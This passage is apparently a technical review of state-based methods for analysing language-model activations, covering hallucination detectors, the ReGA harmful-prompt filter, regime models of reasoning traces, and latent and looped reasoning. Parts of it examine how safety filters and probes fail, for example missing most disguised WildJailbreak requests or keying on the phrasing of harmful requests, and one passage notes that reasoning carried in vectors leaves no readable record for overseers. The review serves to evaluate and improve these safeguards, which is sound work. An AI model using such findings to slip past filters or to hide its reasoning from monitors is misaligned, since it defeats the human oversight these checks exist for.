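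Order still has some influence during training, because the Baum–Welch algorithm uses transitions to determine what each hidden state represents. Order also affects the vectors through attention. But once the weights are fixed, the detector cannot use the order of the abstract states.

### The advantage of the HMM

For Llama2-13B, the versions of PoLLMgraph that use clusters achieved these AUROCs:

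| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| HMM | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Markov chain | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Comparison of repeated answers | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute their detectors' success to "temporal information", meaning the way one state leads to the next. The derivation makes this explanation hard to accept for the HMM. Only the Markov chain detector uses the order of states at prediction time, and it does much worse than the HMM.

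Another possible explanation is the small amount of training data. The detectors were trained on 82 TruthfulQA answers, a tenth of the dataset. At 20 tokens each, these would contain about 1,600 transitions. The Markov chain has to estimate up to 250 × 250 = 62,500 transition probabilities for each kind of answer, so most of those transitions would never appear in the training data. The HMM detector needs only 250 weights at prediction time, and its hidden states let rare abstract states share information with common ones.

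More labelled data also helped the probes and narrowed the HMM's lead over them. On Alpaca-13B, the best of three probes scored 0.67 with 10% of the dataset, compared with 0.85 for the HMM. With 75%, the scores were 0.84 and 0.89. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the probes read only the last layer at the last token, whereas PoLLMgraph uses every token of the answer.

The choice of output-level method also matters. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report that a stronger method without access to activations reached 0.76 on Llama2-13B, above the Markov chain but well below the HMM.

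These results also conflict with those of Song and colleagues, in which HMMs never reached the top five. Derui Zhu and Lei Ma worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the technique can't explain the difference. It could come from the scoring, because PoLLMgraph compares how often true and false answers visit each hidden state, but neither study isolates the cause.

### What the labels pick up

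The label "truthful" may describe something other than truth. When Zhu and colleagues trained PoLLMgraph on some categories of TruthfulQA and tested it on others, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. When they trained it on HaluEval and tested it on TruthfulQA, the AUROC with clusters on Llama2-13B fell from 0.88 to 0.74. The probes did worse, at 0.62 or below.

The detector mistakenly accepted the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, giving every word a low false-answer score. It also rejected correct answers about Napoleon's height and eating watermelon seeds. Zhu and colleagues suspect that unusual combinations of words caused these false alarms.

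*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers the more general explanation that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A detector can then catch an invented answer that has little connection to the question, but not a false answer that the model recalls in the same way as a correct one. The claim about Obama could be a false answer of this kind, since it circulated widely. If so, a more accurate label for the "truthful" states would be "recalling something familiar".

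Even the reference scores come from a model. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to judge the answers, as Song and colleagues did for TruthfulQA. Any systematic mistake by the judge becomes part of the labels, and a detector that repeats the mistake gets a higher AUROC.

### Modelling one property instead of the whole network

A partition made without regard to a property can group examples that have the property with examples that don't. Suppose four texts have the vectors (0, 1), (0, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number reflects the topic and the second is positive only for harmful texts. Two clusters would divide the texts by topic, so each would contain one harmful text and one safe one, and both would have the uninformative label 0.5. Clustering on the second number alone would separate the harmful texts from the safe ones.

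Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, make this kind of argument against modelling the whole network. They build a much smaller model that covers only safety:

1. Collect 512 safe and 128 harmful texts, half of them prompts and half prompts with replies. The safe ones come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with the same name as the model, and the harmful ones from AdvBench.
2. Record the middle layer's vector at the last token of each text, and compress these vectors to eight principal components.
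3. Group the compressed vectors into 32 clusters with k-means.
4. Label each state with the share of its texts that are safe.
5. Estimate the transition probabilities from the safe texts only.

For a new text, the program assigns every token to one of the 32 states and scores the last three. If $\bar{s}_l$ is the state at the last token, $u$ the label of a state and $T$ the probability of a transition, the score is

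$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{2} u(\bar{s}_{l-k}) + \sum_{k=1}^{2} T(\bar{s}_{l-k}, \bar{s}_{l-k+1}).$$

The score ranges from 0 to 5, and a text counts as safe if its score reaches a chosen threshold. A neutral label is 0.8 rather than 0.5 because four-fifths of the training texts are safe.

Wei and colleagues describe the eight components as directions that distinguish safe from harmful inputs. But PCA finds the directions of greatest variation without using the safety scores, so in the example with four vectors it would select the topic. The method therefore depends on texts in which safety, or something correlated with it, is a major source of variation.

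The smaller model is also less flexible. An analyst who has modelled the whole network can keep the same states and relabel them for truthfulness, privacy or style, whereas ReGA needs new texts, components and clusters for each new property. The difference is smaller in practice, because Song and colleagues also built their models from data for each task and found that the best settings varied between tasks.

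### What transitions add to ReGA

On new texts from Alpaca and AdvBench, ReGA achieved an average AUROC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations across six language models with about 7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately:

| Score | Prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| State labels only | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| Transitions only | 0.865 | 0.880 |
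| Both | 0.975 | 0.985 |

In the table, the AUROC is about 0.05 higher with transitions, but the comparison may not be fair. The paper describes the figures as an "averaged AUROC over the tracked states and transitions". If the researchers calculated an AUROC for each of the three states and then averaged them, the first row does not show how well the sum of the three labels would do. Adding three noisy measurements usually gives a better detector than any one of them, so some of the improvement could come from using more steps. For prompts to Qwen, the state labels alone gave an AUROC of 1.000 and the full score gave 0.998.

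A worked example from the paper shows another overlap, this time using the last five states instead of three and a threshold of 5.34. For a request to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, the trace spends three steps in state 8, labelled 0.92, and then two in state 24, labelled 0.12. These labels add up to 3.0. The transition probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00 add about 1.8. The total of 4.8 is below the threshold, so ReGA rejects the request.

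The last two transitions are improbable because safe texts rarely visit state 24, which is also why its label is low. The transition score therefore partly duplicates the label. It adds information only when a trace makes an unusual move between safe states, and even then the move may be harmless. For example, the last two transitions for the question "How to sing a song without drawing attention?" have probabilities of only 0.01 and 0.02, but ReGA accepts the question because all five state labels are at least 0.80.

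The transitions help more with a disguised request from WildJailbreak, a set of attacks. The request asks for advice on moving people without attracting notice, framed as a simulation game. Its five state labels add up to 4.0, an average of 0.8, which is neutral. The transitions add only 1.0, so the total falls below the threshold. Here the transitions provide evidence missing from the labels, but this is a single example, and ReGA caught only 14% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

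### Harmful content or familiar wording

The high AUROC also depends on how easy it is to tell Alpaca from AdvBench. On Vicuna, one of the six models, a version of ReGA with just eight states and two principal components scored 0.988 for prompts. A task that can be solved by dividing a plane into eight regions is a weak test of a method for modelling complex behaviour.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem these datasets can have. The researchers trained probes to separate harmful from ordinary prompts and got over 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets. But a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate, scoring above 95% in most cases. Zeming Wei is an author of both papers.

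The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, the same pair that ReGA uses, still classified 74% to 79% of the harmless AdvBench rewrites as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites to change their form, the probes classified 83% to almost 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned to detect the phrasing of harmful requests more than the harm itself.

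ReGA could have the same weakness, because its state labels come from the same kind of data. Its results on other texts are mixed:

| Texts | Share that ReGA classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and chats from other datasets | 97% |
| Harmful texts from other datasets | 87% |
| Requests for hate speech | 72% |
| Requests for help with crimes | 47% |
| Requests for advice that needs an expert | 36% |
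| Disguised harmful requests | 35% |

On other datasets, ReGA does better than the probes in *False Sense of Security*. It caught 81% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, whereas those probes caught between 0% and 31%. But Wang and colleagues trained the probes for that test on different harmful texts, so the comparison doesn't show that states and transitions explain ReGA's higher rate. Running ReGA on the harmless rewrites would be more informative.

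Results also vary between language models. For Koala, ReGA caught only 53% of harmful texts from other datasets, compared with at least 91% for each of the other five models. Wei and colleagues suggest that Koala represents concepts like safety less clearly. This would limit ReGA because an extracted model can only use distinctions that the network's activations contain.

### ReGA and other safeguards

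Wei and colleagues compared ReGA with four other request filters. They took the harmful prompts from HarmBench and the ordinary ones from a collection of real chats. The figures are averages over the six language models.

| Method | Harmful prompts caught | Ordinary chats accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 97% |
| Neural-network probe | 56% | 99% |
| Markov model of the whole network | 21% | 87% |
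| Asking the language model to judge | 50% | 64% |
| Perplexity filter | 4% | 89% |

The whole-network model does badly here, which supports the case for a narrower one. On three of the six language models, the whole-network model caught 1% of harmful prompts or fewer. But these percentages depend on where the researchers set each threshold, and the model may still rank harmful prompts below safe ones even if its threshold is in the wrong place. An AUROC for each method would have shown whether the ranking or the threshold was at fault.

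The same caution applies to the probe, which accepted slightly more ordinary chats than ReGA. Wei and colleagues say it caught fewer harmful prompts because it cannot model transitions. On Mistral, however, the probe caught 89% of harmful prompts and accepted 99% of chats, while ReGA caught 86% and accepted 98%.

These older language models gave erratic results when asked to judge prompts themselves. Koala flagged 99% of harmful prompts but accepted only 31% of ordinary chats, and Qwen accepted almost every prompt. Newer models are much better at this. When Wang and colleagues asked versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 directly, the models recognised 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful and accepted at least 99.8% of the Alpaca instructions. ReGA's remaining advantage over such a judge is speed. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, ReGA took 0.01 seconds per prompt and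 the judge took 2.86.

### Simple probes on newer models

Probes have improved since PoLLMgraph was tested. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained a linear probe on the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using the best layer for each model, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.940 on TruthfulQA and 0.952 over three datasets, and twelve more complicated designs did no better.

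Most of the information lay along the line from the average vector of the true answers to the average vector of the false ones. Position on this line alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing this direction reduced the probe's performance to chance. The direction accounted for less than 3% of the variation between vectors, so methods that start by keeping the directions with the most variance, as LUNA, PoLLMgraph and ReGA do, could discard it.

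Lee and colleagues' score of 0.940 is not comparable with PoLLMgraph's 0.88, because they gave the models true and false answers supplied by the datasets, whereas PoLLMgraph classified answers that the models had written themselves. When Lee and colleagues took the direction they had found using supplied answers and applied it to answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The directions for different datasets were also nearly at right angles, so a probe for one kind of false answer may not work on another.

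*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports similar figures, from 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA and at least 0.997 on the question-answering part of HaluEval. PoLLMgraph reached only 0.72 on that part of HaluEval with Llama2-13B. This large gap probably reflects a difference in the task as well as in the detector. In the 2026 study, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved the AUROC by at most 0.01.

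Some work on "dynamics", such as *ICR Probe* (2025), tracks how a vector changes from one layer to the next rather than from one token to the next. ICR Probe was designed for answers that models write themselves, but Lee and colleagues tested it on answers they supplied, where it averaged 0.578.

### Averaging a probe along the trace

A probe doesn't have to read only one position. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens in a response and applies a linear probe to the result. If the probe has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, then

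$$w^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(w^\top h_t + b\right).$$

The right-hand side scores every token and averages the scores along the trace, as state labelling does. The two methods differ only in how they score a token. State labelling gives every vector in a cluster the same score, whereas the probe's score changes gradually along one direction. Labelled clusters can capture patterns that a linear probe misses, such as a property that appears only at intermediate values of some activation. But they discard differences within a cluster that the probe can use.

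This makes an averaged probe the natural baseline for LUNA's truthfulness scores and PoLLMgraph's HMM, since all three use every token but ignore the order of the states or vectors they score. Zhu and colleagues only tested probes that each used a single token, so their comparison doesn't show whether grouping the vectors into states helped.

There is some evidence that a detector can benefit from receiving more than an average of a model's internal vectors. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, recorded all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B while it answered questions about short passages, and trained five detectors on about 10,000 answers. Small transformers that received the vectors of individual layers and tokens, with their positions, outperformed a neural network that received only one average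 over all layers and tokens.

Order may have contributed to this result, but the transformers also had more capacity and could treat the layers separately. If a transformer did equally well when the tokens' vectors were shuffled before training and testing, order would not explain its advantage. The same check would work for the transition part of ReGA's score.

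## Regimes in the hidden states of reasoning models

Grouping vectors into clusters records where a network's activations are, but not how they are moving. A switching dynamical system keeps the vectors continuous and groups the movements instead. At each step, a hidden label called the regime selects one of a few linear rules, which turns the current vector into the next one:

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}.$$

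Here $z_t$ is the activation vector at step $t$, usually after compression, and $s_t$ is the regime. Each regime has its own matrix $A$, offset $b$ and amount of random noise $\varepsilon$. The regimes follow a Markov chain with transition probabilities $T$.

Suppose the vector is a single number and there are two regimes. In the first, each step halves the number and adds 1, so repeated steps lead towards 2. In the second, each step only halves the number, which leads towards 0. Starting from 1, one step gives 1.5 in the first regime and 0.5 in the second. A Markov chain over clusters would model this difference as random, because both moves start from the same place. The switching model explains it by the regime, which an analyst can infer from the moves before and after.

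### Fitting the rules and choosing their number

To fit the model, an analyst alternates between the two steps of the Baum–Welch algorithm, adapted to linear rules:

1. Estimate how likely each regime is at each step, given the whole trace. If the number in the example moves from 1 to 1.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the first rule has a probability of 0.83 when both regimes are equally common. If the previous move clearly followed the first rule and regimes persist 90% of the time, the probability rises to 0.98.
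2. Refit each rule by least squares, weighting every move by the probability that it belongs to that regime. Then update the transition probabilities as for an HMM.

Harrasse and colleagues repeat this for 50 rounds. The analyst has to fix the number of regimes, $K$, beforehand, and more regimes nearly always fit better. They therefore choose the $K$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

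$$\text{BIC}(K) = -2\ell + n \ln N, \qquad n = K(K-1) + K\left(d^2 + d + \tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}\right).$$

The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, $\ell$, measures the fit. With $d = 40$ dimensions, each regime has 2,460 parameters of its own. With $N = 40{,}000$ observations, a fifth regime is worth adding only if it raises $\ell$ by about 13,000, or 0.33 per observation.

The choice of $K$ also affects how persistent the regimes appear. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with too many regimes can split one into identical copies and switch between them without changing its predictions. If the original regime persists from one step to the next with probability 0.8, and each step picks one of two copies at random, each copy persists with probability only 0.4.

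### Four regimes in short traces

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a switching model to about 9,800 traces from eight language models, using the sentence-level vectors described earlier. They first fitted a single linear rule to all the moves, which explained about half of the variance in the next vector ($R^2 = 0.51$). The remaining errors formed several clumps, and a Gaussian mixture with four components described them well according to BIC and a similar criterion, so they chose four regimes.

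The clumps are weaker evidence for four modes of reasoning than they may seem. A Gaussian mixture needs several components to describe any distribution that isn't bell-shaped, even one with a single source. The researchers also discarded small moves before fitting the mixture, which removes the moments when a model's state hardly changes. The traces average only about four moves each, or 40,000 in total, so few could show one regime lasting for a while before another replaces it.

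On new traces, the switching model reached an $R^2$ of 0.68. A separate comparison of simplified versions puts the full model at 0.74:

| Version | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a fixed step | 0.35 |

Within 40 dimensions, the extra regimes therefore add 0.16. Some of this gain could come from how the researchers inferred the regimes. Their formula uses only the vectors up to the current one, but the forward–backward procedure they cite also uses later vectors, including the one being predicted. If they applied the full procedure, the scores for models with several regimes are too high.

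The fitted rules are largely specific to the model they were fitted to. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark) scored 0.73 on that model and task, and 0.65 when the same model answered general-knowledge questions. On Mistral-7B, they scored 0.48 on the mathematics and 0.37 on the general-knowledge questions. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four regimes correspond to activities such as breaking down a problem, combining results or getting stuck in a loop, but they did not test these labels against the text.

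Their second experiment is closer to the q/r device, in which an early input changes later behaviour. They inserted misleading prompts into chains of about 50 sentences on twelve topics, such as vaccination and conspiracy theories, and asked the model at each step whether the false claim was true. The answers tended to stay near "no" or shift sharply towards "yes". The researchers fitted three regimes, in which the model rejects the claim, wavers or accepts it. The switching model predicted the final belief correctly 88% of the time for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B.

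The advantage over simpler methods is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of accuracy figures for them. These baselines predict the final belief with 62% to 78% accuracy in the text, but 52% to 68% in the table. Neither set includes the obvious baseline of predicting the final belief from the model's latest answer to the direct question.

### Base models and their reasoning-tuned partners

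Harrasse and colleagues used regimes to compare language models before and after training for reasoning. They studied four pairs of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of broader knowledge. They compressed the vectors with CEBRA instead of PCA. CEBRA trains a small network to place neighbouring sentences of a solution close together.

In the table, persistence is the probability that a regime continues into the next sentence. How "differentiated" the transitions are is the average distance between a regime's transition probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every next regime is equally likely. Each cell gives the base model's value first and the reasoning model's second.

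| Pair | Regimes in use | Persistence | Distance from uniform | Persistence − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

Transitions become more differentiated in all four pairs, which Harrasse and colleagues consider their most consistent result. Persistence rises clearly in Llama-8B but barely changes in Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B, so the claim in the paper's title that reasoning training induces "persistent" states needs qualification.

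The last column, which is not in the paper, shows that the consistent result adds little to the other two. The distance from uniform is the total amount by which a regime's transition probabilities exceed $1/K$. If only the probability of staying exceeds $1/K$, the distance equals the persistence minus $1/K$, however the regime divides its remaining moves. This difference matches the reported distances to within 0.02 in all eight models. The increase in Llama-8B therefore reflects longer-lasting regimes, while the increase in the two smaller Qwen pairs reflects more regimes. Neither increase shows that reasoning models move between regimes in a more definite order.

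The same dependence on $K$ may hide a real change in persistence. Qwen-14B has about three regimes before reasoning training and six afterwards, and more regimes give the model more opportunities to switch. When Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of regimes at five for the three smaller pairs, persistence was higher after reasoning training in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen-14B, it rose from 0.54–0.74 to 0.73–0.85.

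They also checked whether the difference arises simply because reasoning models solve more problems. On 1,116 GSM8K problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the average regime lasted 8.7 sentences in the reasoning model and only 2.9 in the base model. The difference also did not depend on CEBRA's bias towards neighbouring sentences, since it remained in all 12 combinations when they trained the encoder on random pairs of sentences from the same solution.

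None of these controls matches the length of the solutions. Reasoning models usually write much more, so a regime could last for more sentences just because the model spends more sentences on the same part of the problem. Comparing the lengths of regimes as fractions of the whole solution would help to test this explanation.

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages persistence because it rewards a complete solution, which favours sticking with one strategy. This doesn't directly explain the results for the three smaller pairs, whose reasoning models learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers themselves trained Llama-8B on such solutions, persistence fell, while the number of regimes on one benchmark rose from two to nine. They suggest that longer training might be necessary.

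### Testing the Markov assumption

A switching model assumes that the next regime depends only on the current one. If so, the one-step probabilities determine the probabilities two steps ahead. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation. To get from regime $i$ to regime $j$ in two steps, the chain must pass through some regime $k$, so

$$P(s_{t+2}=j \mid s_t=i) = \sum_k T_{ik}T_{kj} = (T^2)_{ij}.$$

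Suppose a model moves between two regimes, A and B, in the repeating pattern AABB. Half of the A's are followed by another A and half by B, so a first-order chain predicts that the model will be in A two steps after an A half the time. It is always in B, because the next regime depends on how long the current one has lasted. A first-order chain over A and B cannot represent this dependence.

Harrasse and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing $T^2$ with the observed two-step matrix $\hat{T}^{(2)}$:

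$$\text{CK} = \frac{\lVert T^2 - \hat{T}^{(2)} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{T}^{(2)} \rVert},$$

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the alternating example, the result is 0.71. They then shuffle the regimes in each sequence and calculate the mismatch again. Reasoning models mostly have a smaller mismatch than their shuffled versions, while the results for base models are more scattered.

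Doing better than a shuffled sequence cannot be evidence for the Markov property. Shuffling makes successive regimes independent, and an independent sequence is a simple Markov chain, so it satisfies the relation perfectly apart from sampling error.

The formula may also give lower mismatches when regimes persist. With five equally common regimes, the two-step matrix has size 1 if the sequence is shuffled, and size 1.5 if each regime persists with probability 0.8 and is equally likely to move to any of the others. The same absolute error then gives a mismatch one third smaller in the persistent case, which could explain part of the advantage of reasoning models.

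Their second test compares a first-order chain with a second-order chain, in which the next regime depends on the previous two. The first-order chain has the better BIC in most runs on reasoning models. With five regimes, the second-order chain has 100 free probabilities instead of 20, so the result could also mean that the traces contain too little data to justify the extra ones. In both tests, the regime sequence comes from a fitting procedure that already assumes a first-order chain. An independent test would need to check whether earlier regimes improve predictions of new vectors.

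Shuffling is more useful in a different control. Harrasse and colleagues put the sentences of each solution in random order before fitting the regimes. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, this shortened the average regime from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. Switching between regimes raised the $R^2$ by 0.061 compared with a single linear rule when the sentences were in their true order, but lowered it by 0.349 when they were shuffled.

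The fitted regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences, which a fixed set of clusters could not explain. But a gradual drift over a solution would also disappear after shuffling, so the control cannot establish that the model switches between distinct modes. The improvements from switching are modest, at 0.04 to 0.12 on GSM8K and MATH-500. In all six comparisons on these benchmarks, the base model benefits more than the reasoning model.

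### What the interventions change

Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their experiments as causal, but only one changes the network. In the other, they keep the fitted rules and randomly swap the regime labels, so some steps use the wrong rule. This makes the predictions much worse, especially in later layers.

This result is almost guaranteed, because the fitting procedure assigned each step to a rule that predicted it well. If someone fitted two lines to a single shapeless cloud of points and assigned each point to the nearer line, swapping the assignments would increase the errors even though the cloud doesn't contain two groups. The swap shows that the fitted rules differ, but the language model doesn't run during the test.

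The second experiment does intervene in the network. Every 20 tokens, as a base model writes, the program finds the reasoning model's regime nearest to the base model's current vector. It then looks up the regime most likely to come next and pushes the base model's activations in the direction that this regime's rule predicts. Since regimes persist about 80% of the time, the most likely next regime is usually the current one. The intervention therefore mostly makes the base model follow the current regime's rule more closely, and seldom moves it to a new stage of reasoning.

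The researchers tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the intervention, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of 50 such GSM8K problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46% of 30. On the other benchmarks, the figures were between 22% and 33%.

The base model's score is zero only because the researchers selected problems that it had failed. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. Some of the improvement would therefore appear without any intervention. Harrasse and colleagues report neither a second set of ordinary attempts nor a push of the same size in a random direction, and both would be needed to attribute the improvement to the regimes.

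They also compared the regimes with the content of the sentences. Another language model sorted each sentence into a stage, such as planning, calculating or checking. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. These figures don't show how much of the regime consists of such sentences, and a regime that covered most of the text would contain a large share of every stage.

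### Dropping unpromising attempts

A program could abandon an attempt early if it enters regimes that often precede wrong answers. Harrasse and colleagues label each regime by how often its traces end in correct answers, much like the state labelling described earlier. Their program, PrefixGuard, starts four attempts and pauses each after a quarter of the allowed length. It scores them on the regimes they visited, the transitions between them and the position of the vectors, then continues only the best attempt. It also starts some new attempts and uses a fixed formula to choose the final answer.

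Majority voting generates several complete answers and picks the most common one. PrefixGuard did better than majority voting in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The results ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 12.5.

Eleven gains out of 12 would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but the individual gains are uncertain. In all but one comparison, the ranges within one standard deviation of each method's mean overlap or touch. The largest gain is from 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, to 100%. Each test set contains only 18 to 50 problems, so one problem can change a score by two to almost six points.

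The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the regimes, because PrefixGuard uses several other signals and a different way of generating attempts, and the paper doesn't report results without the regime scores. A probe that predicts success from the first quarter of an attempt would be a natural alternative.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

When a model writes out its reasoning, an analyst can compare each regime with the sentences written during it. Some newer models do part of their reasoning in vectors that never become text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) attributes the safety concern about such models to this lack of a readable record. State models could be especially useful for studying this hidden reasoning, because it produces no intermediate outputs to test.

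One design reserves several positions between the question and the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes how the final-layer vector at each position becomes the input at the next, where an ordinary model would take a word as input. Researchers call these vectors continuous thoughts. Two common training methods are Coconut, which gradually replaces written steps with continuous thoughts, and CODI, which trains a model to match one that reasons in writing.

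Continuous thoughts can be easy to predict because they do very little. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to produce six thoughts per question and tried to predict each thought from the ones before it. On a task of following links in a graph, copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any fitted rule for both Coconut and CODI. Removing the thoughts hardly affected accuracy, which went from 98.0% to 97.8% for Coconut and stayed at 80.0% for CODI.

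On arithmetic, copying failed, and a small neural network predicted the thoughts slightly better than a linear rule did. Removing the thoughts reduced Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. A regime model of the graph task could therefore have high persistence and predict well while describing vectors that the reasoning model hardly needs. Aswal and colleagues averaged their prediction scores over predictors that used one to five earlier thoughts, so the averages don't show whether the latest thought alone is enough to predict the next one.

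Interventions offer a more direct test. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed one step at a time and measured how much the model's answer probabilities shifted at each later step. In models that reason in words, a change mostly affected the next step. In models that reason in continuous thoughts, the strongest effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early thought to the last one.

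Such skips are a reason to doubt first-order models, since each thought can draw on all earlier ones through attention, but they don't rule out a first-order chain. If every step doubled a disturbance, a change to the first thought would have its largest effect on the last one, even though the effect passed through every thought in between. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by changing the first thought and restoring the second to its original value. In a first-order chain, the later thoughts would then also return to their original values.

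It is uncertain whether continuous thoughts amplify disturbances. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) describe CODI as stable and Coconut as expanding, based on six thoughts from GPT-2 small on 8,792 mathematics problems. One of their measures, the logarithm of the ratio between successive step lengths, rises sharply for Coconut at the third thought, just after an unusually short step. This rise may only reflect a return to the usual length. For example, step lengths of 4, 1 and 4 would give values of −1.39 and 1.39. Measuring the growth of disturbances requires comparing two runs that start close together. Duraipandian and colleagues also did this, by adding noise to the inputs, but did not test whether the differences in stability affect the answers.

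### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models reason by repeatedly applying the same layers to their vectors before producing a word. For a fixed text, the result of each pass depends only on the result of the previous one, so the Markov property holds by design, provided the analyst records the full state. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) writes this update as $h^{(t+1)} = \Phi(h^{(t)})$, the same form as the recurrent networks of the 1990s.

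That state covers every token. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), the state consists of all the tokens' vectors and the keys and values from the latest pass. In Huginn, a looped language model, tokens settle after different numbers of passes, and later tokens can settle before earlier ones, so an analyst who followed only one token might conclude that the model had finished while others were still changing.

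The pattern a state model shows also depends on which layers it records. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for up to 128 passes. In three of them, each layer's output settled to a fixed vector that differed from layer to layer, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. For the other three, a state model that recorded every layer would show a repeating cycle, but one that recorded the same layer on each pass would show the model settling into a single state.

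Close to a fixed vector $z^*$, one linear rule describes the movement, like a single regime. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, calculate this rule directly from the network instead of fitting it to traces. If $J$ is the matrix of the network's local responses to small changes, then

$$z_{t+1} - z^* \approx J\,(z_t - z^*).$$

Researchers found that in two looped networks, FPRM and HRM, one component swings around the fixed vector and shrinks more slowly than the rest. It keeps disturbing the other components, so they can't settle faster than it does. If it shrinks by 10% per pass, it takes about 44 passes to reach 1% of its original size, compared with seven for a component that halves each pass.

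Park and Rusch then halved or removed the slow component once and let the unmodified network continue. The linear rule correctly predicted how the other components would respond and how many passes the network would save. Removing the component left the answer unchanged. They had fitted nothing to these runs, so this is much stronger evidence than a swap of labels inside a fitted model. This evidence applies only near the end of the computation. Suppressing the swings in FPRM before its answer had stabilised made its performance worse.

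Earlier in the computation, a single linear rule may not be enough, but a model with several regimes could describe how the network approaches an answer. The network in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) is a useful test case because it produces a marker whenever it switches between writing text and reasoning in vectors. An analyst could fit regimes without using the markers and then check whether the regimes change where the markers occur.

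## Checking extracted states where the right answer is known

Researchers who extract states from a language model usually have no list of correct states to compare them with. They can create one by designing a machine with known states, then training a network on its output or putting that output in a prompt. This lets them check whether the network's activations contain the machine's states and, separately, whether the network uses them.

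### Beliefs about a hidden machine

Someone who sees only the output of an HMM can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers.

One of their HMMs, called Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs A, B or C. State 1 outputs A 85% of the time and B and C 7.5% of the time each. States 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, with B and C as their respective most likely symbols.

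If $\eta$ is the belief before symbol $x$, written as a row of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the machine moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and outputs $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

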